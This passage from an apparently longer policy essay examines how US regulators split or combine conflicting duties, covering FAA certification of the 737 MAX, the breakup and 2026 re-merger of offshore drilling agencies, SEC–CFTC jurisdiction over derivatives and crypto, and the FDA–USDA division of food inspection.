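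The NTSB cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations. The Transportation Department must answer them in writing within 90 days, but it can reject them, as the FAA did on cargo fires. But if the board could write rules, it would have to investigate its own rules after a crash. The board is less protected from the president than from the FAA. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown.

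### How the FAA certified the 737 MAX

The 1996 amendment did not specify who should check an aircraft's design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all of this work, and for decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to do some of it on its behalf. Those engineers reported to FAA specialists. Under a 2005 rule, the agency could instead authorize a company to run its own certification unit. The company chose the unit's members, who reported to company managers. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

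Supporters of delegation have a practical case. A manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that taking back all certification work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American aviation had also become very safe while the FAA was delegating more.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the amount by which MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not know about it. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly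 until the plane crashed. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Several official inquiries followed, and they disagreed about delegation. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, led by a former NTSB chairman, concluded that the FAA was too little involved in reviewing MCAS to judge it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees who were acting for the FAA. In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of these employees reported feeling undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled some of the agency's own engineers on safety questions after Boeing objected.

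A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was much less critical, reporting in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and needed improvement more than replacement. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. A regulator whose only mandate is safety may still miss something that a company conceals from it.

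The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. In December 2018 the agency itself estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had told pilots how to respond to the failure, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash it was one of the last major regulators to ground them. Safety had supposedly been the FAA's highest priority for 22 years when it made these decisions. It may simply have trusted pilots too much, so its conduct doesn't prove that it was protecting Boeing.

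Less than a month before the Lion Air crash, Congress had passed a law directing the FAA to delegate more fully to company units. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, reversed part of this. The FAA now has to approve the individual members of these units, and managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check the assumptions behind critical design features before it delegates certain findings about them. The act kept both delegation and the FAA's duty to encourage civil aeronautics.

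The new law did not prevent serious manufacturing mistakes at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and listed the FAA's weak inspections as a contributing factor. The FAA limited Boeing's production afterward. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new MAX planes, which it had stopped allowing in 2019.

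### One agency for leases, royalties and rigs

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, combining these jobs in one agency looked like an obvious mistake.

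But combining leasing, revenue and safety in one agency in 1982 had been a reform. Before then, the US Geological Survey collected royalties and supervised leases, while another bureau sold the offshore leases. A commission found that the Survey, an agency of scientists, was losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year and could not stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. The House Appropriations Committee complained that dividing offshore work had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". *Reform in Real Time*, by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, points out that few people at the time worried about combining the three functions. They were more likely to ask why the new agency had not received onshore drilling as well.

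The Interior secretary, James Watt, set up MMS by order and gave it two main divisions. One, based near Denver, collected revenue. The other evaluated the seabed, leased it and regulated drilling, so the same division sold the leases and checked the rigs. It worked mostly from New Orleans and smaller offices along the Gulf, about a thousand miles from the revenue office.

MMS did not keep up with the industry's growth. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2016 that MMS's permitting and inspection staff fell by 36 percent between 1983 and 2010. Offshore oil production rose by 185 percent between 1982 and 2007. By the time of the explosion, MMS had about 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

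### What the inquiries said about the mix

In its January 2011 report, President Obama's commission on the spill traced the immediate causes to mistakes by the well's operator, BP, and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean (Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). It also blamed the way the government had set up the regulator. The commission wrote that MMS had, from its creation, "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its safety mandate (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). The agency also lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. Bob Graham, one of the commission's two chairmen, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

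Interior's inspector general had already reported that nine employees in a program that accepted royalties as oil and gas instead of cash had taken gifts from companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. A second report, in May 2010, described inspection staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting and fishing trips between about 2000 and 2007.

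Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS on May 19, 2010, one month after the explosion and before the commission had reached its conclusions. The revenue office separated that October. Leasing and safety stayed together until October 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over rig safety.

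Britain had already taken offshore safety away from its energy department in 1991, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and Norway had separated its safety regulator in 2004. The commission's chairmen thought the American split did not go far enough, because the new offices still answered to the same senior official at Interior.

### Carrigan's challenge to the usual account

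Carrigan doubts that MMS's revenue role made it a lax regulator, although his broader comparison found that regulators with other jobs perform somewhat worse on average. MMS's safety and revenue divisions barely worked together. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, shows that in 2008 about 69 percent of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana, while about 56 percent of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1 percent in Louisiana. The computer systems were so poorly connected that the revenue division had trouble getting production data from the safety division. He argues that, if anything, the safety division made it harder to collect revenue.

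Critics had also pointed to a 1997 change that let MMS pay for part of its offshore work with rents from oil companies. This change did not reward MMS financially for approving wells, because Congress fixed the amount of rent it could keep. Approving a well could eventually reduce the rents, since they came from leases that were not yet producing oil.

Carrigan puts more weight on politics. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, although companies did not yet have the technology to drill there safely, and in 2006 it told MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. MMS officials testified at 22 congressional hearings with a substantial discussion of regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at one between 1996 and 2009, and that one was mainly about onshore drilling. Public opinion also changed. In a 1990 Gallup poll, people said by almost four to one that they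 would put the environment before economic growth, but by early 2010 growth was 15 percentage points ahead. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

Carrigan's evidence against the revenue explanation is strong, but his argument from Congress's complaints is less convincing. He argues that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been damaging safety regulation, and that nearly all its complaints were about uncollected royalties. But his own count of hearings shows that Congress had almost stopped looking at regulation, so we can't infer much from how rarely it complained about safety.

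He also found that before 1997, the offshore division's budget tended to shrink when the revenue division's budget grew. This is only a correlation, and Congress set both budgets, but it suggests the revenue job may have hurt safety by competing for money, much as breeder reactors had drawn money from safety research at the Atomic Energy Commission.

The gift scandals also involved the inspection side. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarizes Carrigan's view that the worst behavior was mostly in the revenue division. That is true, but the Lake Charles office, which was also implicated, inspected rigs. One employee there said that many inspectors had worked for the oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Moving their office to a different bureau would not change these ties.

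Carrigan accepts that the conditions for a conflict existed inside the offshore division, where leasing and safety were closely connected. He argues that politicians and the public decided which goal took priority, and that a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. He thinks people would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, and a separate agency might at least have objected in public.

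### What the split changed

Interior introduced its most important new safety rules in October 2010, a year before it separated leasing from safety, so the disaster explains them better than the reorganization does. One rule required independent checks of well designs and more testing of blowout preventers, the equipment meant to seal a well in an emergency. Another required companies to adopt plans for managing safety risks. MMS had been working on that idea since the early 1990s and had begun to turn it into a rule in 2006.

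By April 2015 the new safety bureau had 92 inspectors in the Gulf region, up from 55 five years earlier. Hiring engineers was harder. Even after the government approved a 25 percent pay supplement, starting salaries were about $40,000, roughly half of what the industry offered, according to the CSB.

The two offshore bureaus still worked closely together day to day. A task force identified 49 points where they depended on each other. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that they still shared a computer system and an office building in New Orleans, and a senior official said that staff could "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Carrigan calls the breakup largely symbolic and thinks this may have been useful, because a more drastic reorganization could have given a brief public reaction to the spill a lasting effect. This is an odd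 way to defend a safety reform, because public attention to rare disasters is almost always brief.

Separation also did not keep the safety rules up to date. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) found that the rules for companies' oil spill response plans still dated from 1997. The safety bureau began trying to update the rules soon after it opened in 2011, but as of May 2026 its proposal was stuck elsewhere in the Interior Department. The bureau had also met its target for the most valuable kind of unannounced spill drill only once in seven years. These findings support the commission chairmen's worry about leaving the safety regulator inside Interior, but also show that the separate bureau was not working especially well.

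### Leasing and safety come back together

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays separate and reports to a different assistant secretary.

The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives efficiency as the main reason for the merger. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, although their offices were already in the same places. The order says all safety rules adopted since the spill remain in force, and it tells the new agency to expand its inspection program and report on this within a year. It also says the merger will help advance the administration's goals of "energy dominance" and critical minerals production. Within a week the new agency had published a proposed notice for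 what could become the first federal lease sale for offshore critical minerals (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*).

The order answers the concern about conflicts of interest by arguing that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mostly blamed failures by companies, not the way MMS was organized. That reading is selective, because the presidential commission blamed the companies first but also said that the agency's design had worked against safety from the beginning.

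Democrats and environmental groups objected that the merger reverses a central reform made after the spill. Some former investigators of the old agency warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats on the energy and natural resources committees asked GAO to investigate the plan (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

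Carrigan's research partly supports the merger, because it shows how much leasing and safety staff depend on each other and how badly an earlier split of offshore work went before 1982. But it does not support the order's choice of which conflict to guard against. Interior kept revenue collection separate, although Carrigan found little sign that it had corrupted regulation. Interior recombined leasing and safety, although he thought the two could conflict and political pressure to drill had pushed the agency toward leasing. The new agency's director has nine months to set up "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement. Those lines will matter a lot if the director is also under pressure to sell leases.

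### Changing the words or the structure

The new wording helped FAA leaders answer manufacturers that complained about the cost of a rule. It did not give the agency more engineers or specify how closely it should watch Boeing, and Congress had said it did not intend to change how the FAA worked. The 2020 law was more useful because it covered specific decisions, such as who approves the company employees who act for the FAA and what happens to a manager who pressures them.

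The offshore split was the larger formal change, but Salazar had made it by order, and Burgum could undo it the same way less than fifteen years after the two bureaus opened. The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have put a version of the split into law, but it was never enacted. The NTSB's separation is a better test of what structure can achieve. Congress put it in a statute and stated the reason, and the board has criticized the FAA for half a century. Its job was also much easier to protect, because an investigator does not have to approve planes or wells.

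## The SEC and the CFTC: dividing futures, swaps and crypto

Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling each had one agency whose jobs could conflict. American finance has had nearly the opposite problem for fifty years, with two agencies doing similar jobs and new products that don't clearly belong to either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), founded in 1934, oversees stocks, bonds and similar investments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which opened in 1975, oversees futures and most swaps.

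For these agencies, the closest thing to safety is protecting customers from fraud and from losing their money when a firm collapses. Both agencies also have mildly promotional mandates. According to their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the SEC's mission includes helping companies raise capital, and the CFTC's is to promote the "integrity, resilience, and vibrancy" of its markets.

### Why one product can look like both

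A security is, roughly, a claim on somebody else's business. A person who buys a share hopes the managers will make the investment grow. The managers know much more about the business than the buyer does, so securities law mostly requires them to disclose information.

A commodity future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. A wheat farmer can sell futures in the spring to lock in a price for the harvest, and a miller or a speculator takes the other side. Nobody promises to make the wheat more valuable, so there is less to disclose. Futures law is aimed more at people who manipulate prices and traders who can't pay what they owe.

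This distinction worked well enough for crops. But a future on a company's stock is both a contract for later delivery, like a wheat future, and a way to bet on a business. Someone with inside information can profit from it as easily as from the stock.

### Exclusive jurisdiction and the Shad–Johnson accord

Until the 1970s a small office in the Department of Agriculture regulated futures on a list of farm products. Food prices then rose sharply, and Congress wanted a stronger regulator. The Chicago Board of Trade, the largest futures exchange, wanted protection from the SEC, which had recently claimed jurisdiction over the Board's plan to trade stock options. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC, defined "commodity" to cover almost everything except onions, and gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over commodity futures. The agriculture committees wrote the bill, with help from Philip Johnson,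 a lawyer for the Board, and kept the agency under their supervision.

The first big fight was over Ginnie Mae certificates, which are securities that represent government-backed shares in a pool of home mortgages. In 1975 the CFTC let the Board of Trade offer futures on them, over the SEC's objections. In 1981 the SEC let a rival exchange offer options on them, which give the holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price. The Board of Trade sued, and a federal appeals court in Chicago sided with it in March 1982 because the 1974 law put these options under the CFTC.

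John Shad, chairman of the SEC, and Philip Johnson, by then chairman of the CFTC, had already negotiated a compromise. Under the Shad–Johnson accord, the SEC would regulate options on securities, including the mortgage certificates, and the CFTC would regulate futures, including futures on broad stock indexes. The court said that agencies could not agree between themselves to change the jurisdiction Congress had set by statute. Congress wrote the accord into law within a year.

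Shad and Johnson could not agree on who should regulate futures on a single company's stock, so they banned these futures. The ban was supposed to be temporary but lasted until December 2000, when Congress put the futures under both agencies. They never became popular in the United States, and the last American exchange for them closed in 2020. It's hard to say how much the ban or the double set of rules contributed to this, because investors could already make similar bets with options.

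The accord didn't cover products invented later. In 1989 the SEC approved "index participations", which let small investors buy something like a share in a whole stock index. The futures exchanges sued. The same appeals court found that the product had features of both a security and a future, and that the statute therefore gave the CFTC sole jurisdiction over it. The stock exchanges had to stop trading it. A few years later they offered investors much the same thing through exchange-traded funds, which are clearly securities because they hold the stocks themselves.

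### Swaps: from neither agency to both

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. By the 1990s banks were trading huge amounts of swaps privately. In 1998 the CFTC's chairwoman, Brooksley Born, published questions about whether swaps needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve chairman and the SEC chairman objected publicly the same day. They had a serious reason to object. Futures had to trade on an exchange, so a court might refuse to enforce a privately traded swap if it was legally a future. Even asking the question could create doubt about whether contracts worth trillions of dollars were enforceable.

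Congress resolved the uncertainty in 2000 by exempting most swaps between large firms from regulation by either agency, though the SEC could still pursue fraud in some of them. The face value of privately traded derivatives, which greatly overstates the money at risk, grew from about $95 trillion in 2000 to over $670 trillion in mid-2008. The insurance company AIG used a type of swap to insure other firms against losses on mortgage investments, but did not set aside enough money to pay them. The government had to rescue AIG in 2008, eventually committing about $182 billion.

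The majority of the official commission on the financial crisis called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". But AIG did have a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which missed the danger. Congress also created this gap on purpose, so a turf fight between two agencies can't fully explain it, although the old dispute over what counts as a future supplied the main argument for creating it.

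The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 closed most of the gap and divided swaps along the existing line between the two agencies. The SEC got swaps based on a single security, a single loan or a narrow index, and the CFTC got nearly everything else. The SEC therefore regulates a swap in which a bank insures a client against one company's default, while the CFTC regulates the same kind of swap on a broad index of companies. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC in late 2012, but the SEC's registration rules only took effect in 2021.

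| Product | Federal market regulator |
| --- | --- |
| A company's stock, or an option on it | SEC |
| A future on wheat, oil or a broad stock index | CFTC |
| A future on one company's stock | Both |
| A swap on interest rates or a broad index of corporate debt | CFTC |
| A swap on one company's debt | SEC |
| Bitcoin that a customer buys outright | No full supervisor, but the CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation |

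### Why Congress never merged them

Most countries with large financial markets have a single regulator for securities and futures, and Americans have often proposed one. After the stock market crash of October 1987, a presidential commission under Nicholas Brady concluded that stocks, options and futures had become one market and that one agency should coordinate the most important rules. As Treasury secretary, Brady tried in 1990 to move stock-index futures to the SEC. In March 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed fully merging the SEC and the CFTC. The Obama administration left a merger out of its 2009 plan, even though the financial crisis was the best opportunity for one in decades.

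The main obstacle to merging the SEC and the CFTC is that they answer to different congressional committees. The House financial services committee and the Senate banking committee oversee the SEC, while the agriculture committee in each chamber oversees the CFTC. Farm products are now a small part of futures trading, but overseeing the CFTC gives members who otherwise work on crop insurance and food aid influence over Wall Street and donations from it. They would probably lose both in a merger. Barney Frank, who chaired the House financial services committee during the 2008 financial crisis, favored a merger but thought it was politically impossible for this reason.

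There are also better arguments for keeping two agencies. Farmers and grain companies use futures to reduce risk, and they worry that a merged agency would neglect their market. The futures exchanges argue that rules for small investors don't suit a market made up largely of professionals. I don't find the worry about neglect a very convincing reason for the CFTC to oversee interest-rate swaps.

### The Howey test applied to XRP

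Crypto reopened the dispute because a token can resemble a share in a startup when a company first sells it and a commodity later, once people use it. The legal test for whether such a sale involves a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about the W. J. Howey Company, which sold strips of a Florida orange grove to out-of-town buyers. Most of them also hired the company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court decided that the buyers were really investing in a business. Under the Howey test, an arrangement is an "investment contract", and so a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

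The SEC first applied this test to a token in 2017, in the case of an investment scheme called The DAO, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). XRP, a token associated with the payments company Ripple, is a harder example. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, at the very end of Jay Clayton's term as chairman. Clayton now runs Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

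Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions. In July 2023 Analisa Torres, a federal judge in New York, ruled that these sales met the test for investment contracts. The buyers had paid money, which Ripple pooled and used to build up the market for XRP, so the buyers gained or lost together. Ripple had also told them that its work would increase demand for the token.

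Ripple had sold another $757 million of XRP on crypto exchanges, where trades were anonymous and buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another XRP holder. Torres concluded that these buyers could not reasonably have been relying on Ripple's efforts in the same way, so these sales were not securities transactions.

Judge Torres's ruling gave hedge funds more legal protection than it gave ordinary people, which is odd because the law is meant mainly to protect the public. Less than three weeks later, Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same courthouse, rejected Torres's distinction in a case about a different company. The Ripple case ended in August 2025 with a $125 million penalty and no ruling from a higher court.

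### The SEC's lawsuits and the industry's preference

Under Gary Gensler, its chairman from 2021 to January 2025, the SEC argued that most tokens were securities and that exchanges listing them were breaking the law. In June 2023 it sued two of the largest, Binance and Coinbase. The CFTC had sued Binance that March and had called one of its tokens, BUSD, a commodity, while the SEC called it a security. Both could be right because the legal definition of a commodity is so broad, but companies could not tell from the two complaints which rules to follow. A judge later dismissed the SEC's claim about BUSD.

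Critics, including some of the SEC's own commissioners, called this "regulation by enforcement," meaning that the agency sued companies without first writing rules that fit them. Coinbase had formally asked for such rules in 2022. Gensler answered that the law was already clear and the companies just didn't like it. A judge let most of the Coinbase case go ahead in 2024, but in January 2025 an appeals court said the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write new rules. The SEC dropped both exchange cases in the first months of Trump's second term.

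Most of the industry wanted the CFTC instead. Securities law requires issuers to file regular reports, but a widely used token may have no company behind it to file them. Securities law also usually separates the exchange, the broker and the firm holding customers' assets, while crypto exchanges tend to do all three jobs. The CFTC lets a futures exchange list a new contract a day after certifying that it meets the rules, which is how bitcoin futures began trading in December 2017. These are reasonable objections to securities law, but a company that simply wanted less supervision would make the same ones.

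The CFTC is also much smaller. In the 2024 fiscal year, its budget was $365 million and it had about 700 employees, compared with about $2.1 billion and nearly 5,000 employees at the SEC. Fees on securities trades offset the SEC's budget, while the CFTC has to compete for general tax money. These figures suggest that the CFTC would need a lot more money to supervise a large retail market as well. They don't show that it is bad at its present job, because the SEC has many more firms to watch.

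### What FTX does and doesn't show

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud.

Part of the harm seems connected to the jurisdictional gap. The CFTC could sue an exchange for fraud in bitcoin trading but could not license it, inspect it or make it keep customers' assets separate. The SEC claimed authority over exchanges that listed securities, but nobody had settled which tokens were securities. So neither agency was inspecting FTX's American exchange, where the company's new managers later found a shortfall.

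LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX bought in 2021, was already under CFTC supervision and had to keep its customers' assets separate. Those assets were still there after FTX collapsed. FTX's Japanese subsidiary was under similar rules, and its customers could withdraw their money again from February 2023. This is decent evidence that the rules helped, although both businesses were small and Bankman-Fried may have had less reason to take assets from them.

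Most of the missing money, however, belonged to customers of FTX's main exchange, which operated from the Bahamas and officially excluded Americans. A clearer division of authority between the SEC and the CFTC would probably not have brought that exchange under either agency's oversight, and stealing deposits was already illegal. Most customers are due to recover more than the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, but they missed the large rise in crypto prices since then.

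The CFTC might not have caught the fraud either if it had been in charge. Bankman-Fried was one of the most prominent supporters of a 2022 bill from the leaders of the Senate agriculture committee that would have given the CFTC authority over exchanges like his. The agency's chairman, Rostin Behnam, later told senators that he and his staff had met with FTX's people ten times in 14 months about an application from LedgerX. Those meetings apparently didn't reveal what was happening to the deposits.

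### FIT21 and the CLARITY Act

In May 2024 the House passed the FIT21 bill by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor. The bill would have put a token under the CFTC if its network was working and sufficiently decentralized, meaning that no person or company controlled it, and otherwise mostly under the SEC. The Senate never voted on the bill. In July 2025 the House passed a successor, the CLARITY Act, by 294 to 134.

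The Senate's version grew to more than 600 pages. It would have formally split oversight but given the CFTC most of the control, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics told NPR that this was the industry's way of avoiding scrutiny, which executives denied. On September 15, 2026, the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to move forward, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

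This vote was on whether to begin debate, not on final passage (EconoTimes, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, 2026). Opponents thought the safeguards were too weak whichever agency enforced them, and Democrats had also pushed for limits on officials' own crypto businesses. In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing that the bill closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to start again.

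### What the agencies have done without Congress

The two agencies have meanwhile tried to settle the dispute themselves. In their memorandum of March 11, 2026, the SEC and CFTC rejected a "turf war" mentality and agreed to plan inspections together, share data and consult each other early in investigations. The memorandum replaced a similar agreement from 2018. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the era of duplicate enforcement was over (Foley & Lardner, 2026). The agencies may also share the SEC's headquarters, according to *Documenting Harmony* (2026).

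Six days later the SEC published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto, and the CFTC said it would follow the same reading. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026), the SEC classified digital commodities, collectibles, tools and stablecoins (tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) as "not securities". Stocks and other securities in token form remain securities. A token that is not itself a security can still become part of an investment contract if its seller promises buyers profits from the seller's work, as Howey did with its orange groves, and it can later stop being part of one.

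The interpretation gives companies a clearer answer than they had in 2023, but a future SEC could revise it. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns that it may not bind courts and does not settle how state securities laws apply. The SEC and CFTC also stated that the interpretation does not change either agency's legal authority. An SEC declaration that a token isn't a security does not by itself give the CFTC the power to supervise the exchanges where people buy it.

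After the Senate vote, the CFTC tried to get some of that power anyway. In September it sent a proposed crypto rule to the White House for review (Law360's *CFTC Sends Crypto Rules To White House After Bill Stalls*). In October it outlined a way to use part of the Dodd–Frank Act to claim some authority over direct purchases of crypto (Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*). The CFTC is stretching an old law to cover a new product, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic. This may be hard to defend in court, since the CFTC had spent years telling Congress that it lacked this authority.

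### Harmful delay or a useful check?

The main arguments against having two agencies are delay and forum shopping, in which companies seek the regulator they expect to treat them best. The agencies' dispute over jurisdiction kept single-stock futures illegal for 18 years, and after more than a decade of crypto trading, Congress still hasn't decided who should supervise the main crypto exchanges. Companies can design a product to fall under one agency or lobby Congress to move it there, which gives an agency that wants jurisdiction a reason to look accommodating. It's hard to measure how often this weakens the rules, because a company may prefer an agency that is more competent or better suited to its product.

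Defenders of the arrangement can point to cases where one agency corrected the other's excessive caution. The CFTC allowed futures on stock indexes in 1982, when the SEC had doubts about them, and pension funds now use them routinely to reduce risk. For years the SEC refused to approve funds that held bitcoin directly, although it had approved funds that held bitcoin futures. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the SEC had not justified the difference. The CFTC's regulated futures market made the SEC's position much harder to defend, and the SEC approved the funds in January 2024.

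A second agency can also notice a danger that others prefer to ignore, as the CFTC did with swaps under Born. But the other regulators and Congress stopped her, so having two agencies did not help much in that case.

The check also depends on the two agencies being able to disagree. Michael Selig became the CFTC's chairman in December 2025 and was the only member of its five-seat commission. Trump had already ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House. In their memorandum, both agencies committed to a "minimum effective dose" of regulation. That should reduce the contradictory lawsuits that companies complained about under Gensler, but it also makes either agency less likely to object if the other is too lenient.

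## The FDA and the Department of Agriculture: dividing food by product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) divide American food by its ingredients, so both can oversee a single factory. The FDA oversees frozen cheese pizza, while USDA's meat inspectors, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), oversee pepperoni pizza. The dividing line is 2 percent cooked meat or poultry, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ensuring Safe Food* (1998).

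The FDA is supposed to inspect a high-risk food plant at least once every three years and any other plant at least once every five. FSIS inspects a meat-processing plant at least once per shift, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). Suppose a factory makes pepperoni and cheese pizzas on two shifts a day, five days a week. Over five years, FSIS would inspect the pepperoni pizzas about 2,600 times, and the FDA might inspect the cheese pizzas once.

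Meat carries more dangerous bacteria than most pizza ingredients, but FSIS has already inspected the pepperoni before it reaches the pizza factory. Food Safety News counted three inspections of its ingredients before the pizza gets to a store. The division of sandwiches is harder to explain. Members at a 2004 U.S. House hearing heard that USDA inspected open-faced meat sandwiches and the FDA inspected closed ones. FSIS didn't have enough inspectors to visit every sandwich maker daily, so it had kept the open-faced kind, which was less common, and left the rest to the FDA.

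| | FDA | FSIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foods | Nearly 80 percent of the food supply, including produce, dairy and most seafood | Meat, poultry, processed egg products and catfish |
| Facilities | About 75,000 domestic and 125,000 foreign | About 7,100 domestic |
| Inspection staff | 432 investigators (July 2024) | About 6,500 (August 2023) |
| Domestic inspections | Every three or five years | Every carcass at slaughter, and at least once per shift in processing |

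State inspectors do some of the FDA's work under contract. Even so, the FDA missed its domestic inspection targets between 2018 and 2023 and averaged 917 foreign inspections a year against a target of 19,200.

It's less clear that daily inspection makes meat much safer. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that inspectors who look at every carcass can spot a diseased animal but can't see bacteria. The law requires these inspections, so Congress pays for them whether or not they are the best use of the money.

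### Two laws signed on the same day

President Theodore Roosevelt signed two food laws on June 30, 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's filthy packing houses. The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors inside slaughterhouses, and companies needed their approval to sell meat across state lines. The Pure Food and Drug Act covered other foods, but the government could act only after a product was on the market, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Safety*.

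The meat industry had its own reasons to accept close inspection. Several European governments had restricted American meat, and a federal stamp could reassure foreign buyers. The packers also persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspections.

USDA originally enforced both laws. Its Bureau of Animal Industry, which employed veterinarians, inspected meat, and its Bureau of Chemistry enforced the other law. The Bureau of Chemistry's regulatory work later passed to the FDA. In *Message to Congress on Plan IV to Implement the Reorganization Act*, President Franklin Roosevelt (1940) proposed moving the FDA to the new Federal Security Agency, a forerunner of today's health department.

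When Roosevelt moved the FDA out of USDA, he wrote that its work was "unrelated to the basic functions" of the department and needed coordination with the Public Health Service. His message didn't mention a conflict of interest with USDA's promotion of farming, though there had been real conflicts. In the 1930s the FDA was trying to limit residues of lead arsenate, an insecticide that many apple growers relied on, and in 1937 Congress barred it from spending money on laboratory studies of the spray's toxicity. The plan that moved the FDA also abolished the separate Air Safety Board and gave its accident investigations to a board that also wrote aviation rules, so keeping conflicting jobs apart was probably not Roosevelt's main concern.

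Congress's agriculture appropriations subcommittees still fund the FDA, and the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle blames this arrangement for the gap between the FDA's budget and that of FSIS.

Meat inspection also stayed in a department that helps farmers sell meat. USDA supervises the industry-funded program behind the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Despite this role, it has sometimes regulated meat strictly. USDA treated *E. coli* mostly as a problem for cooks to solve until 1993, when undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak in which four children died. The outbreak led FSIS to ban the sale of raw ground beef containing the strain responsible. Industry groups sued and lost. In 1994 Congress also gave food safety its own undersecretary, separate from USDA's marketing officials.

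### Who was watching the eggs in Iowa

In August 2010 two Iowa companies, Wright County Egg and Hillandale Farms, recalled more than 500 million eggs that might have contained salmonella. The outbreak probably made about 1,939 people ill, according to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2010). Health departments reported 3,578 infections with the outbreak strain, which is a common one, between May and November, and the CDC subtracted the 1,639 it would have expected in a normal year. The true number was probably higher, because most people with food poisoning never get a laboratory test.

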